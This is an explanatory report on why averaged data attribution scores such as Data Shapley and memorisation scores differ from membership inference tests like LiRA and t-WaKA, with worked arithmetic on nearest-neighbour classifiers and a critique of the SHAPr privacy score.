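# Why averaged data attribution scores can miss the training points that matter to one trained model

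## Scores for a learning algorithm and tests of one trained model

Data attribution is a branch of machine learning research that gives each training example a score for how much it affects a model's output or performance. Membership inference, which belongs to privacy research, tries to determine from a trained model whether a given example was in the training data. One organisation can need both. *WaKA* (Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm that trains a classifier on film reviews and sells access to its predictions. Attribution scores could help the firm share the proceeds among the reviewers, and membership tests could show how much the service reveals about whose reviews were in the training data.

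Most attribution scores describe a learning algorithm, because they average over many models it could have produced. A membership inference attack examines one of those models, the target model. The learning algorithm here is the whole training procedure, including random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A random seed is the number that fixes those choices, so running the algorithm on the same data with two seeds produces two different models.

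Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on patient records and releases it. A patient may ask whether her record was in this model's training data, which is a yes-or-no question about one past training run. Before the release, the hospital may ask which records would be exposed if they were in the data. That question is about risk across all the models it might train, so an average is a good answer to it. An engineer who sees the model make a strange prediction may ask which records changed this model's behaviour. The engineer wants the size of each record's effect on one model, which can be zero even for a record that was in the data.

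### Three attribution scores

Let D be a training set of N examples, and let U(S) be the performance of the model that the learning algorithm produces from a set S of them. Performance can mean accuracy on a test set or the model's confidence on a single example. The simplest score for an example z is the leave-one-out effect:

Leave-one-out effect of z = U(D) − U(D without z)

The two terms should differ only in z, but this is hard to arrange with neural networks because a second run with a new seed gives a different model even on the same data. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the leave-one-out effect as highly sensitive to this randomness, and gives this as one reason why influence functions, which approximate the effect without retraining, may work badly on language models. The usual remedy is to repeat the subtraction with different seeds and average the results. *LoRIF* (2026)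 picked 50 training examples at random and, for each of 50 seeds, trained a small language model once on all the data and once without each of the 50 examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data order, and the results were averaged over the seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls this kind of score "expected leave-one-out" and treats it as a ground truth for testing methods that need less computation.

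The Data Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took over from game theory, also varies the company that z keeps:

Data Shapley value of z = (1/N) × the sum, for k = 1 to N, of the mean of [U(S with z added) − U(S)] over all sets S of k − 1 other examples

The Shapley value of z is the gain in performance from adding z, averaged first over all subsets of one size and then over all sizes. It can differ from the leave-one-out effect. In a dataset of two identical examples, where either one alone raises performance from 0 to 1, removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Each has a Shapley value of ½, because it adds 1 to the empty set and 0 to the set that contains the other copy. The two values add up to the total performance of 1. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) lists this property among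 the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou also found the Shapley value more useful in practice. When they searched three datasets for mislabelled examples, using a different kind of model for each, leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for logistic regression but only about as well as random inspection for the other two models.

A Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight, so about half of it comes from models trained on less than half of the data. Wang and colleagues point out that the score is also identical for every model the algorithm might produce. They call this a conceptual problem that the literature often overlooks, because a retraining-based Shapley value measures a training point's average contribution to the learning algorithm, which can differ considerably from its contribution to the deployed model.

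Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score, for an example with input x and label y:

Memorisation score = Pr[a model trained on D predicts y for x] − Pr[a model trained on D without the example predicts y for x]

The probabilities are taken over the algorithm's random choices, with the rest of the dataset held fixed. The score is close to 1 for a mislabelled photograph if models predict its given label only when they have trained on it, and close to 0 for a typical photograph that they would classify correctly anyway. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5. The score equals the leave-one-out effect on the probability of predicting the example's own label, averaged over seeds. Feldman and Zhang (2020) call it self-influence in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They estimate it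 from models trained on random subsets, so their estimates also average over the other training data.

Any of these scores can measure a training example's effect on the prediction for that same example, which Mesana and colleagues call self-attribution, or on predictions for held-out examples, which they call test-attribution. The memorisation score is a self-attribution score. Data Shapley values are usually test-attribution scores, averaged over a test set, though the formula does not require this. Mesana and colleagues conjectured that self-attribution would track privacy risk more closely than usefulness. One reason to expect this is that a membership attack queries the model on the suspected example itself.

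### The membership game and the loss-threshold attack

Privacy researchers define membership inference through a game between a challenger and an adversary. In the version in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the challenger draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to pick an example from the training set or draw a fresh one from the population. The adversary receives the example with its correct label, may query the model and sample from the population, and has to guess whether the example came from the training set. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) set out an earlier form of the game and measured the adversary's success by its advantage, which is the share of members it calls members (the true positive rate) minus the share of non-members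 it calls members (the false positive rate).

The simplest membership inference attack needs only the model's loss on the example. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold, which is the same for every example. Yeom and colleagues analysed a similar attack, in which the chance of guessing "non-member" rises in proportion to the loss. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, that attack's advantage equals the generalisation gap, meaning expected accuracy on training data minus expected accuracy on new data. Feldman notes that memorisation scores, averaged over a dataset's examples and over datasets, also equal the generalisation gap. Attribution and membership inference therefore agree on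 these averages, but they differ on single examples and single models.

Carlini and colleagues tried the loss-threshold attack on an image classifier with 92 per cent test accuracy, trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership should be most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent with the highest loss, it was right every time. A high loss is therefore good evidence that a picture was absent from training, but a very low loss mostly means that the picture is easy to classify.

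### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues, corrects for this by working out what each example's score would look like in both cases. It relies on shadow models, which the attacker trains on known data to imitate the target model. For one example, the attack runs as follows.

1. Draw many datasets from the population. On each, train one shadow model with the example added and one with the example left out.
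2. Query every shadow model for its confidence p in the correct label and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas their log-odds follow a roughly normal curve.
3. Fit one normal curve to the log-odds from models trained with the example and another to those from models trained without it. This takes four numbers, two means and two standard deviations.
4. Query the target model and compute its log-odds on the example.
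5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve. Guess "member" if the ratio, or its logarithm, exceeds a chosen threshold.

The justification is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a threshold on the likelihood ratio identifies the most members at any given false positive rate. The lemma requires the tester to know the true distributions of models in the two cases. LiRA reduces each model to one number and approximates the true distributions with fitted curves, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that these approximations are accurate.

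In most of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models on random subsets of the data, arranged so that each example was in half of them, and reused these models for every example. Their offline version of the attack takes less computation. It computes how often a model not trained on the example would be as confident as the target model, so it needs no shadow models trained on that example. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it identified at most 20 per cent fewer members than the full attack did with the same number of shadow models.

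The number of shadow models matters a good deal. With eight, each standard deviation is estimated from about four observations. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) showed that LiRA and the rival attack RMIA are two settings of one formula that differ in how many quantities they estimate for each example. On its 12 test cases, settings that estimate fewer quantities generally did better with eight shadow models but worse with 254, and the order switched at around 32 to 64. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that newer methods still do not beat LiRA with more than 128 shadow models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks.

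### What each measure holds fixed

The other training data, the random seed, and the presence of the example itself can all vary between training runs. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) uses this observation to classify membership games, and attribution scores can be classified the same way. In the most general game, everything changes from round to round, including the example. Other games fix the model, the example, or the example together with the rest of the dataset, and the attack's success rate means something different in each.

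| Measure | Other training data | Random seed | The example's own presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, two runs with one seed | Fixed | Fixed | Compared, in against out |
| Expected leave-one-out effect | Fixed | Averaged over | Compared |
| Memorisation score, as defined | Fixed | Averaged over | Compared |
| Memorisation score, as Feldman and Zhang estimate it | Averaged over | Averaged over | Compared |
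| Data Shapley value | Averaged over | Averaged over, if runs are repeated | Compared |
| Game for one example | Redrawn every round | Redrawn | Set by the coin |
| Game for one example in one dataset | Fixed | Redrawn | Set by the coin |
| Game for one model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed; the coin picks a member or a non-member |
| LiRA's verdict on a target model | Fixed in the target, redrawn for the shadow models | Fixed in the target, redrawn for the shadow models | Unknown in the target, known in the shadow models |

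The games for one example measure what this report calls per-record risk, which is how well an attack does against that example over repeated trials. They suit the hospital's question. The patient's question is about one target model, and LiRA answers it by combining a single observation of that model with observations of many others. None of the attribution scores in the table uses an observation of the target model. As Mesana and colleagues remark, leave-one-out and Shapley scores don't depend on any specific model. None of the membership rows fits the engineer's question, and the closest match for it is the leave-one-out effect with the seed held fixed.

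### Measuring an attack

An attack gives every example a score and guesses that those above a threshold are members. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

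Carlini and colleagues argue that averages of this kind hide what matters for privacy. They imagine one attack that identifies a known 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anyone. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first fully exposes a few people while the second is useless. They prefer to measure the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack catches when it wrongly flags almost no non-members. On CIFAR-10, with one false alarm allowed per thousand non-members, the loss-threshold attack caught 0.0 per cent of members and LiRA caught 8.4 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, they caught 0.0 and 27.6 per cent. The two attacks' accuracies on CIFAR-10 were much closer, at 59.4 and 63.8 per cent.

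Even this measure usually pools many examples, which can badly understate the risk to one of them. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result from Aerni and colleagues that, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the true positive rate for a single example could reach 99.9 per cent while the population average stayed at 4 per cent.

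### One example and two target models

Take an example on which models trained with it have log-odds that follow a normal curve with mean 6, and models trained without it a normal curve with mean 2. Both standard deviations are 1. In terms of confidence the means are about 99.8 and 88 per cent, so a typical model classifies the example correctly either way. When the two standard deviations are equal, the log likelihood ratio reduces to a straight line, which Brännvall gives in general form:

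Log likelihood ratio = (difference of the means / variance) × (score − midpoint of the means) = 4 × (score − 4)

A target model with log-odds of 5.5 on the example gets a score of 4 × 1.5 = +6, which means that log-odds of 5.5 are about 400 times as likely under the "with" curve as under the "without" curve. A second target model from the same learning algorithm has log-odds of 2.5 and gets 4 × (−1.5) = −6, so its log-odds are about 400 times as likely under the "without" curve. The example's self-attribution score, measured in log-odds, is the difference of the means, 6 − 2 = 4. It is 4 for both target models because the calculation uses neither of them.

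The loss-threshold attack uses the target model's loss but has no baseline to compare it with. The member's log-odds of 5.5 give a loss of about 0.004. An easier picture might have log-odds of 7, and so a loss of about 0.001, in a model that never trained on it. Any threshold low enough to classify that picture as a non-member would also classify the member as a non-member.

The memorisation score is low for this example, even though an attacker could easily detect that it was in the training set. A model always gives the right answer when its log-odds are above 0, meaning its confidence in the correct label is above one half. Nearly every model trained with the example meets this condition, as do about 98 per cent of those trained without it. The memorisation score is therefore at most about 0.02, and by Feldman's criterion the example has not been memorised. But by the formula that Jälkö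 and colleagues use for a single record, its AUC is about 0.998, and at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent an attacker would detect it in about 82 per cent of the models trained on it. The score misses this because it measures only whether the answer is right, and the membership signal here is entirely in the confidence.

The probability that a candidate is a member depends on the attacker's prior belief as well as the likelihood ratio. A log likelihood ratio of +6, or about 400 to 1, makes membership about 99.8 per cent likely if half of all candidates are members, but about 80 per cent likely if one in a hundred is. Most evaluations assume the even split. Jebreel and Sánchez object that real training sets are usually a small part of a larger population, so they tested LiRA with members making up 10 per cent of candidates or less.

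The standard deviations may also be too small. In experiments the "population" is normally a finite pool, and each shadow model trains on a large part of it, often half. The training sets overlap, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. Jälkö and colleagues show that drawing half of the pool can cut the measured variance by about half. If the standard deviations of 1 came from such an experiment, and all of the spread came from the choice of data, the values for fresh data would be about 1.4 and the AUC would fall from 0.998 to 0.977.

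A log likelihood ratio of +6 is evidence that the example was in the training data, but it does not measure how much the example affected the target model. Measuring that would require rerunning the same training with the same seed but without the example. The log-odds might then fall by 4, by 1, or hardly at all. The model at 2.5 also shows the difference between membership and effect. About one in 4,000 models trained with the example would have log-odds that low. LiRA would wrongly call the example a non-member, even though the model's confidence on it is what one would expect if the model had never trained on it.

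## Attribution scores that guessed membership at chance on nearest-neighbour models

Mesana and colleagues tested whether examples that matter a great deal across the models that could be trained on a dataset are more likely to be in any one model's training data. They used attribution scores as membership attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers and compared them with attacks that look at the target model's loss. The attribution scores did no better than chance. But in a second experiment, some of the same scores were good at predicting which examples an attacker would expose most often. The two findings are compatible, and for the simplest nearest-neighbour models, basic arithmetic explains most of both.

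### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores its training examples and labels a new example by a vote among the k stored examples closest to it. Training involves no random choices, so two k-NN models with the same k can differ only in their data. Mesana and colleagues define the loss on an example as the share of its k nearest neighbours that have a different label. With k = 5, the loss can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

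A training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and votes for its own label. With k = 1 no other vote counts, so the loss on a training example is always 0 (unless the data contain an identical example with another label). With k = 5 the example pushes out what would have been its fifth neighbour, which lowers the loss by 0.2 if that neighbour had a different label and changes nothing otherwise. Membership can therefore change the loss much more at k = 1 than at k = 5. Mesana and colleagues chose k = 1 as the least private setting and k = 5 as a common one in practice.

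These classifiers do poorly on raw images and text because distances between points with many coordinates become nearly equal. Mesana and colleagues therefore first used a pretrained neural network to convert each image or text into a shorter list of numbers that places similar items close together.

The advantage of k-NN for this subject is that researchers can calculate exactly what they would have to estimate for a neural network. A Data Shapley value normally requires a sum over every subset of the training data, which is out of reach for more than a few dozen examples. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found a formula for k-NN that needs little more than sorting the examples by distance. Let m(i) be 1 if the i-th nearest of N training examples has the same label as the query, and 0 if not. The calculation starts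 with the farthest example and works inwards:

Value of the farthest example = m(N) / N

Value of the i-th nearest = value of the (i+1)-th nearest + [m(i) − m(i+1)] / k × min(k, i) / i

A self-attribution score uses the training example itself as the query, so the score is the value of the nearest example, i = 1. Mesana and colleagues call this score self-Shapley.

### WaKA and t-WaKA

Mesana and colleagues also designed their own attribution score, WaKA (Wasserstein k-NN attribution). Like LiRA, it compares the losses of models trained with an example to the losses of models trained without it. LiRA is used to judge which of these two groups an observed loss fits better, while WaKA measures how far apart the groups are, without using an observed loss.

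The distance it uses is the 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are piles of sand, it is the least work that turns one pile into the other, counted as the amount of sand times the distance moved. Let F_with(l) be the share of models trained with the example that have a loss of at most l, and F_without(l) the same share for models trained without it. Then:

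WaKA = (1/k) × the sum, over l = 0, 1/k, …, 1, of |F_with(l) − F_without(l)|

The models are all the k-NN models that subsets of the training data could produce. Instead of building them, the algorithm sorts the data by distance from the query and counts the subsets in which adding the example would displace a neighbour with a different label. A neighbour in position j contributes a factor of 1/2^j, so distant examples have little effect, and Mesana and colleagues used only the nearest 100.

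The self-attribution version, self-WaKA, has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Adding an example to a k-NN model can only lower the loss on that example or leave it alone, so all the sand moves in one direction. In that case the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the two average losses. Self-WaKA is then the average fall in an example's loss when it joins a random subset of the other data. At k = 1 it is simpler still, because the loss with the example is always 0:

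Self-WaKA at k = 1 = the share of models trained without the example that get its label wrong

This is also the example's memorisation score, averaged over random subsets of the rest of the data as in Feldman and Zhang's estimates. Self-Shapley averages the same falls in loss but gives every subset size equal weight, whereas self-WaKA gives every subset equal weight. As expected, the two rank examples almost identically. Mesana and colleagues found rank correlations between them of 0.98 to 1.00 at k = 1 and 0.93 to 0.99 at k = 5 on four datasets.

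To turn WaKA into a membership attack, Mesana and colleagues added one number, the target model's loss on the example. The resulting score, t-WaKA, splits the sum at that loss:

t-WaKA = (1/k) × [the sum of |F_with(l) − F_without(l)| over l at or above the target's loss − the same sum over l below it]

If the target's loss is 0, nothing lies below it and t-WaKA equals +WaKA. If the target's loss is 1, t-WaKA equals −WaKA, because both shares are 1 at l = 1 and the first sum vanishes. Other losses give values in between, so WaKA limits the magnitude of t-WaKA and the target's loss determines its sign. At k = 1, t-WaKA can only be +WaKA or −WaKA.

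### Forty-eight games

The membership experiment used six datasets: Adult (census records), Bank (telemarketing records), IMDB and Yelp (reviews), and CIFAR-10 and CelebA (images). Mesana and colleagues ran 48 games on each dataset. In each game, they randomly split the training examples into halves, gave one half to a k-NN model, and drew 100 examples from the two halves together. Each attack then ranked these examples by how likely they were to be in the model's half. They repeated this for every k from 1 to 5. LiRA used 16 shadow models, and adding more did not visibly improve its results.

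Besides LiRA and t-WaKA, the experiments included two attacks based on the target model's confidence. Conf compares that confidence with that of a single k-NN model built from about 100 nearby examples. Conf-calib samples several such models, much as LiRA uses shadow models, so it can account for how much the confidence on a given example normally varies.

Mesana and colleagues report that every attribution score they tried had an average AUC close to 0.5. LiRA, t-WaKA and Conf-calib had higher, similar AUCs at almost all values of k. The published table gives the share of members that each attack caught at k = 5 when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-members. Random guessing would catch 5 per cent of members.

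| Dataset | LiRA | t-WaKA | Conf | Conf-calib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 ± 17% | 13 ± 15% | 6 ± 11% | 14 ± 19% |
| Bank | 10 ± 16% | 10 ± 19% | 5 ± 7% | 12 ± 17% |
| CelebA | 7 ± 9% | 8 ± 12% | 6 ± 7% | 8 ± 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 ± 24% | 15 ± 16% | 5 ± 10% | 14 ± 17% |
| IMDB | 10 ± 16% | 14 ± 18% | 6 ± 11% | 12 ± 19% |
| Yelp | 11 ± 17% | 13 ± 17% | 7 ± 9% | 10 ± 16% |

The spreads are wide because each game is small. About 50 of the 100 examples are non-members, so a 5 per cent false positive rate allows two or three false alarms. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 48 games, the standard error of each average is about a seventh of the spread, or about 2.5 percentage points for LiRA on Adult. LiRA, t-WaKA and Conf-calib never differ by more than 4 points on any dataset, which is too little to rank them. In the preprint by Mesana and colleagues, t-WaKA led LiRA on Adult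 by 17 per cent to 12, but that lead is gone from the published table. The gap between these attacks and Conf does stand out on most of the datasets. On CelebA, even LiRA is barely above chance.

Conf fails even though it uses the target model. At k = 5, membership lowers an example's loss by at most 0.2, while the choice of which half of the data to train on can change it by much more. For example, a review with equal numbers of positive and negative neighbours might have a loss of 0.2 or 0.8 depending on which of them are in the target's half, whether or not the review itself is there. Comparing the target with one other model can't separate this variation from the effect of membership, but comparing it with many models can at least show how large the variation is.

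The clearest advantage of t-WaKA was speed. On IMDB it finished the attacks for all five values of k in about 140 seconds, while LiRA took 1,709, though Mesana and colleagues point out that their LiRA code was not optimised for k-NN. t-WaKA is faster because it calculates the two loss distributions instead of sampling them. It does this using one k-NN model built from both halves of the dataset. An auditor has the full dataset, but an outside attacker would need a good substitute.

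The two attacks also ranked examples in similar orders at k = 1, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on three datasets and 0.75 on Bank. With exact loss distributions, they would agree on every example with a loss of 0, because both would rate such an example as more likely to be a member the more often models trained without it get it wrong. By k = 5, the correlations fell to between 0.45 and 0.65. Mesana and colleagues suspect that 16 shadow models are too few at higher values of k, but they left the question open.

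### Why the attribution scores had to fail

Mesana and colleagues found that attribution scores made ineffective attacks, although they write that one might expect the opposite. They believe this is because attribution methods evaluate an example with respect to all possible models, whereas LiRA and t-WaKA can use the loss of a particular one. This explanation is on the right track but can be made stronger. If the scores depend only on the pool, the design guarantees an expected AUC of 0.5, which could have been worked out without an experiment.

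An AUC averages over pairs of one member and one non-member. A pair counts 1 if the member has the higher score, 0 if the non-member does, and one half if they tie. The scores were fixed before the random split, so when exactly one of two examples is in the target's half, each is equally likely to be the member, whatever their scores. If their scores differ, the pair is equally likely to count 1 or 0, which averages to one half. If their scores are equal, the pair always counts one half. The expected AUC is therefore exactly 0.5.

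This argument doesn't depend on k-NN models, Shapley values or the quality of the scores. Even a ranking by the exact probability that an attacker would expose each record would have an expected AUC of 0.5. So the result can't count against attribution scores as measures of risk.

The argument assumes that each score was fixed before the split. Mesana and colleagues do not specify which data they used to compute the plain attribution scores in these games. Since t-WaKA used one model built from the whole dataset, they may well have computed the other scores from the whole dataset too, in which case the derivation applies exactly. They might instead have scored each example against the target's half, first adding the example if it was missing. The expected AUC would then be very close to, but not exactly, 0.5, because members and non-members would both be scored alongside a random draw from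 the rest of the pool, with non-members having just one more companion among the 12,000 or so. The reported result rules out a third possibility, that they gave a score of zero to every example missing from the half, because this would have revealed membership directly and produced an AUC well above 0.5.

With 50 members and 50 non-members, the AUC of a useless score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 in a single game and about 0.008 when averaged over 48 games. The derivation therefore predicts an average between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. The paper's "close to 0.5" is consistent with that range, although the paper gives no separate figure for each score.

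The derivation also shows that the attribution scores fail because they contain no observation of the target model, not because they average over all possible models. The loss of a single model trained on another random half of the pool would do just as badly, because that half was drawn independently of the target's. And t-WaKA succeeds even though it uses exactly the same averages as WaKA.

A score of this kind could predict membership better than chance if membership were not random. For example, the firm that sells predictions about film reviews might use Shapley values to decide which reviews to buy, one of the uses Mesana and colleagues have in mind. Reviews with high values would then be more likely to be in its training data, so an attacker who could calculate the values would have an advantage before querying the model. That advantage would come from knowing how the firm selects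 its data, and would be the same for every model trained on that selection.

### Four film reviews

A pool of four reviews is enough to show all of this in numbers. Reviews A, B, C and D lie on a line at 0, 2, 3 and 5, and the distance between two reviews is the gap between their positions. A is positive and the other three are negative. Each game trains a 1-NN classifier on two of the four reviews.

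For review A, the formula of Jia and colleagues starts with 0 for the farthest review, D, because D's label doesn't match A's. The value stays at 0 for C and B, whose labels don't match either. The last step adds 1 because A matches itself, so A's self-Shapley value is 1, the highest possible. Whatever other reviews are in the training set, adding A changes the model's prediction for A from wrong to right.

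At the other extreme, a review has the same label as all the others. If all four reviews in the pool were negative, the formula would start at 1/4 and never change, so each review would have a self-Shapley value of 0.25. This value comes entirely from adding the review to an empty training set, which raises performance from 0 to 1. When the training set already contains another review, that neighbour gives the right label, so the loss is 0 with or without the review.

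In the pool with one positive review, B, C and D fall between these extremes. For each review, seven non-empty training sets can be made from the other three. The self-WaKA column in the next table gives the share of those sets that lead to a wrong label.

| Review | Label | Self-Shapley | Self-WaKA | Loss if in | Loss if out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 | Positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, at 2 | Negative | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 if the model trained on A and D, otherwise 0 |
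| C, at 3 | Negative | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| D, at 5 | Negative | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Three attackers now rank the reviews. The first uses self-Shapley values. The second uses the target's loss and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. The third uses t-WaKA, which here is self-WaKA with a plus sign if the loss is 0 and a minus sign if it is 1. Each attacker gets an AUC for each of the six possible training sets, which are equally likely.

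| Training set | Self-Shapley | Target's loss | t-WaKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| A and D | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| B and C | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| B and D | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| C and D | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The self-Shapley attacker gives the same ranking every time. That ranking is perfect when the training set is A and B and exactly backwards when it is C and D, and the six results average to 0.5.

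The attacker who uses the loss does better but cannot tell apart reviews with a loss of 0. When the model has trained on A and C, all four reviews have a loss of 0, so this attacker can only guess. Under t-WaKA, a loss of 0 on A is much stronger evidence of membership than a loss of 0 on C, because a model trained without A would have got A wrong. t-WaKA combines the attribution score, which shows which reviews the loss could expose, with the loss, which shows which of those were in this model's training set. Combining them does not always help. When the model has trained on C and D, t-WaKA ranks B above both because B happens to have a loss of 0, which would happen less often by luck for a more exposed review. Over all six training sets, though, t-WaKA does better than either the attribution score or the loss alone.

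### Where self-attribution does work

In a separate experiment, Mesana and colleagues made many random splits of the training data, ran LiRA against the resulting k-NN models, and recorded the attack success rate for each example, which is the share of guesses that were right. They then sorted the examples by attribution score and looked at how the success rate changed along the ranking.

The success rate for inferring membership rose with self-Shapley and self-WaKA at both k = 1 and k = 5. On IMDB the rise was gradual. On Bank the success rate stayed near 50 per cent, the level of chance, up to about the 70th percentile of self-WaKA and then climbed steeply.

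The four reviews behave in the same way. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the loss is 0 is right about A every time, about B in two-thirds of cases on an even mix of members and non-members, and about C and D half the time. The self-Shapley column puts the reviews in exactly this order, although as a membership attack it averaged 0.5. More generally, suppose that a share p of the 1-NN models trained without an example get it wrong. The attacker is always right when the example is a member and right with probability p when it is not:

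Attack success rate at k = 1 = (1 + p) / 2

But p is very nearly equal to self-WaKA, so at k = 1 a good attack's success rate has to rise with self-WaKA, just as a pool-only score has to fail in the membership games. Mesana and colleagues measured an average success rate of 56 per cent on Bank and 70 per cent on CIFAR-10. By the same formula, these correspond to 1-NN error rates of about 12 and 40 per cent. With an error rate as low as Bank's, most examples would have a p near zero, which fits the long flat stretch of the Bank curve.

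At k = 5 the connection is weaker, because self-WaKA measures how much an example lowers its own loss on average, while how easily an attacker can detect that drop also depends on how much the loss varies for other reasons. The rising curves at k = 5 are therefore better evidence for self-attribution than those at k = 1. Average success rates were lower at k = 5, at 53 per cent on Bank and 62 per cent on CIFAR-10, as expected when an example has only one vote in five.

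Mesana and colleagues also state that the rank correlation between success rates and attribution scores is high across datasets, but the table they cite gives the correlations between self-WaKA and self-Shapley instead. The same table appears in the same place in Mesana's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Privacy/Utility tradeoff through the lens of data valuation* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter. The evidence for the claim is therefore the curves, which show a clear trend but don't measure how closely individual examples follow it.

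### Exposed examples that help and exposed examples that harm

Test-attribution scores tracked attack success less closely and in a different pattern, with higher success rates at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. Attacks on the examples that most reduced test accuracy had high success rates on every dataset. Mesana and colleagues take this as evidence against a common belief that only the most valuable examples carry a serious privacy risk.

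Review A is both harmful and exposed because its label differs from those around it. Suppose that the test set contains a negative review at 1.2, whose nearest neighbours in the pool are B, A, C and D, in that order. The Shapley formula gives A a value of −0.25 for this test review, because A supplies the wrong answer whenever B is missing from the training set. Someone who ranked the pool by usefulness would put A at the bottom and might wrongly conclude that an attacker would have no interest in it.

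Removing low-value data can also unbalance the classes. On Yelp, where the smaller class makes up 40 per cent of the reviews, Mesana and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest Shapley values first, and a disproportionate number came from the smaller class. Examples of a rarer class are more likely to have neighbours with the other label, which lowers their value to those neighbours and raises their own p. Two other versions of WaKA, which the researchers designed for choosing data to remove or add, kept the classes better balanced.

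At the other end of the ranking are examples that help test accuracy a lot. Some of these probably sit in sparse regions, where few others could supply the right answer for the test points or for the example itself, but most do not. In an experiment on synthetic data with two classes and k = 5, Mesana and colleagues repeatedly removed the highest-valued fifth of the examples. The examples with the highest self-Shapley values lay on the boundary between the classes. Those with high test-Shapley values lay between the boundary and the outer edge of the data, where an example has many neighbours of its own class to help and is unlikely to be misclassified itself.

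For other kinds of model, the arithmetic no longer determines in advance whether k-NN scores can predict exposure. Mesana and colleagues ran LiRA against logistic regression models and compared its success rate on each example with self-WaKA at k = 1. The relationship was weaker than for k-NN but still significant. There was also much less risk to predict, since average success rates ranged from 50.3 per cent on Bank to 54.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. They leave neural networks to future work.

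## Shapley values used as a privacy risk score

On nearest-neighbour models, the scores that best predicted exposure measured an example's effect on the prediction for that same example. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021) had earlier proposed, in *SHAPr*, a score based on a record's effect on predictions for held-out examples. They argued that a record's Data Shapley value, averaged over a test set, shows how susceptible the record is to membership attacks. They wanted a measure that gives each training record its own risk, does not depend on any particular attack, and is quick to compute. Holistic AI's *SHAPr*, a page in a software library's documentation, still presents the score as a ready-made privacy metric.

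### Test accuracy as a stand-in for memorisation

Duddu and colleagues reason that attacks succeed on records the model has memorised, and conjecture that a record's contribution to test accuracy indicates how much the model has memorised it. Feldman's theory gives the conjecture some support, since it holds that a classifier must memorise rare examples to do well on similar rare cases in the test data.

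They make an exception for backdoored records, which an attacker plants in the training data to teach the model a hidden response to some trigger. A model can memorise these without any gain in ordinary test accuracy. The same is true of accidentally mislabelled records, the standard example of memorised records, so the exception applies to much more than backdoors.

Another problem for the conjecture is that training points can have positive values without being exposed. In the pool of four film reviews with the same label, every review has a positive value for a test review with that label, but none is exposed.

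SHAPr uses zero as its threshold and treats every record with a positive Shapley value as susceptible. Shapley values add up to the model's total performance, so the average value is positive for any model with some accuracy. Zero separates records that help the model from records that harm it, but it doesn't follow from the definition that zero also separates susceptible records from safe ones.

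### Values computed from the target's own outputs

Duddu and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour formula of Jia and colleagues to avoid retraining a neural network on subsets of the data. They ran the target model on every training and test record and used its outputs as coordinates. They calculated each training record's Shapley value for a k-NN classifier that used those coordinates. This took minutes on the smaller datasets and about 90 minutes on the largest.

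The shortcut changes what the score measures, because it averages over k-NN models built from subsets of the data, but the coordinates all come from one trained network. A different network would give different values.

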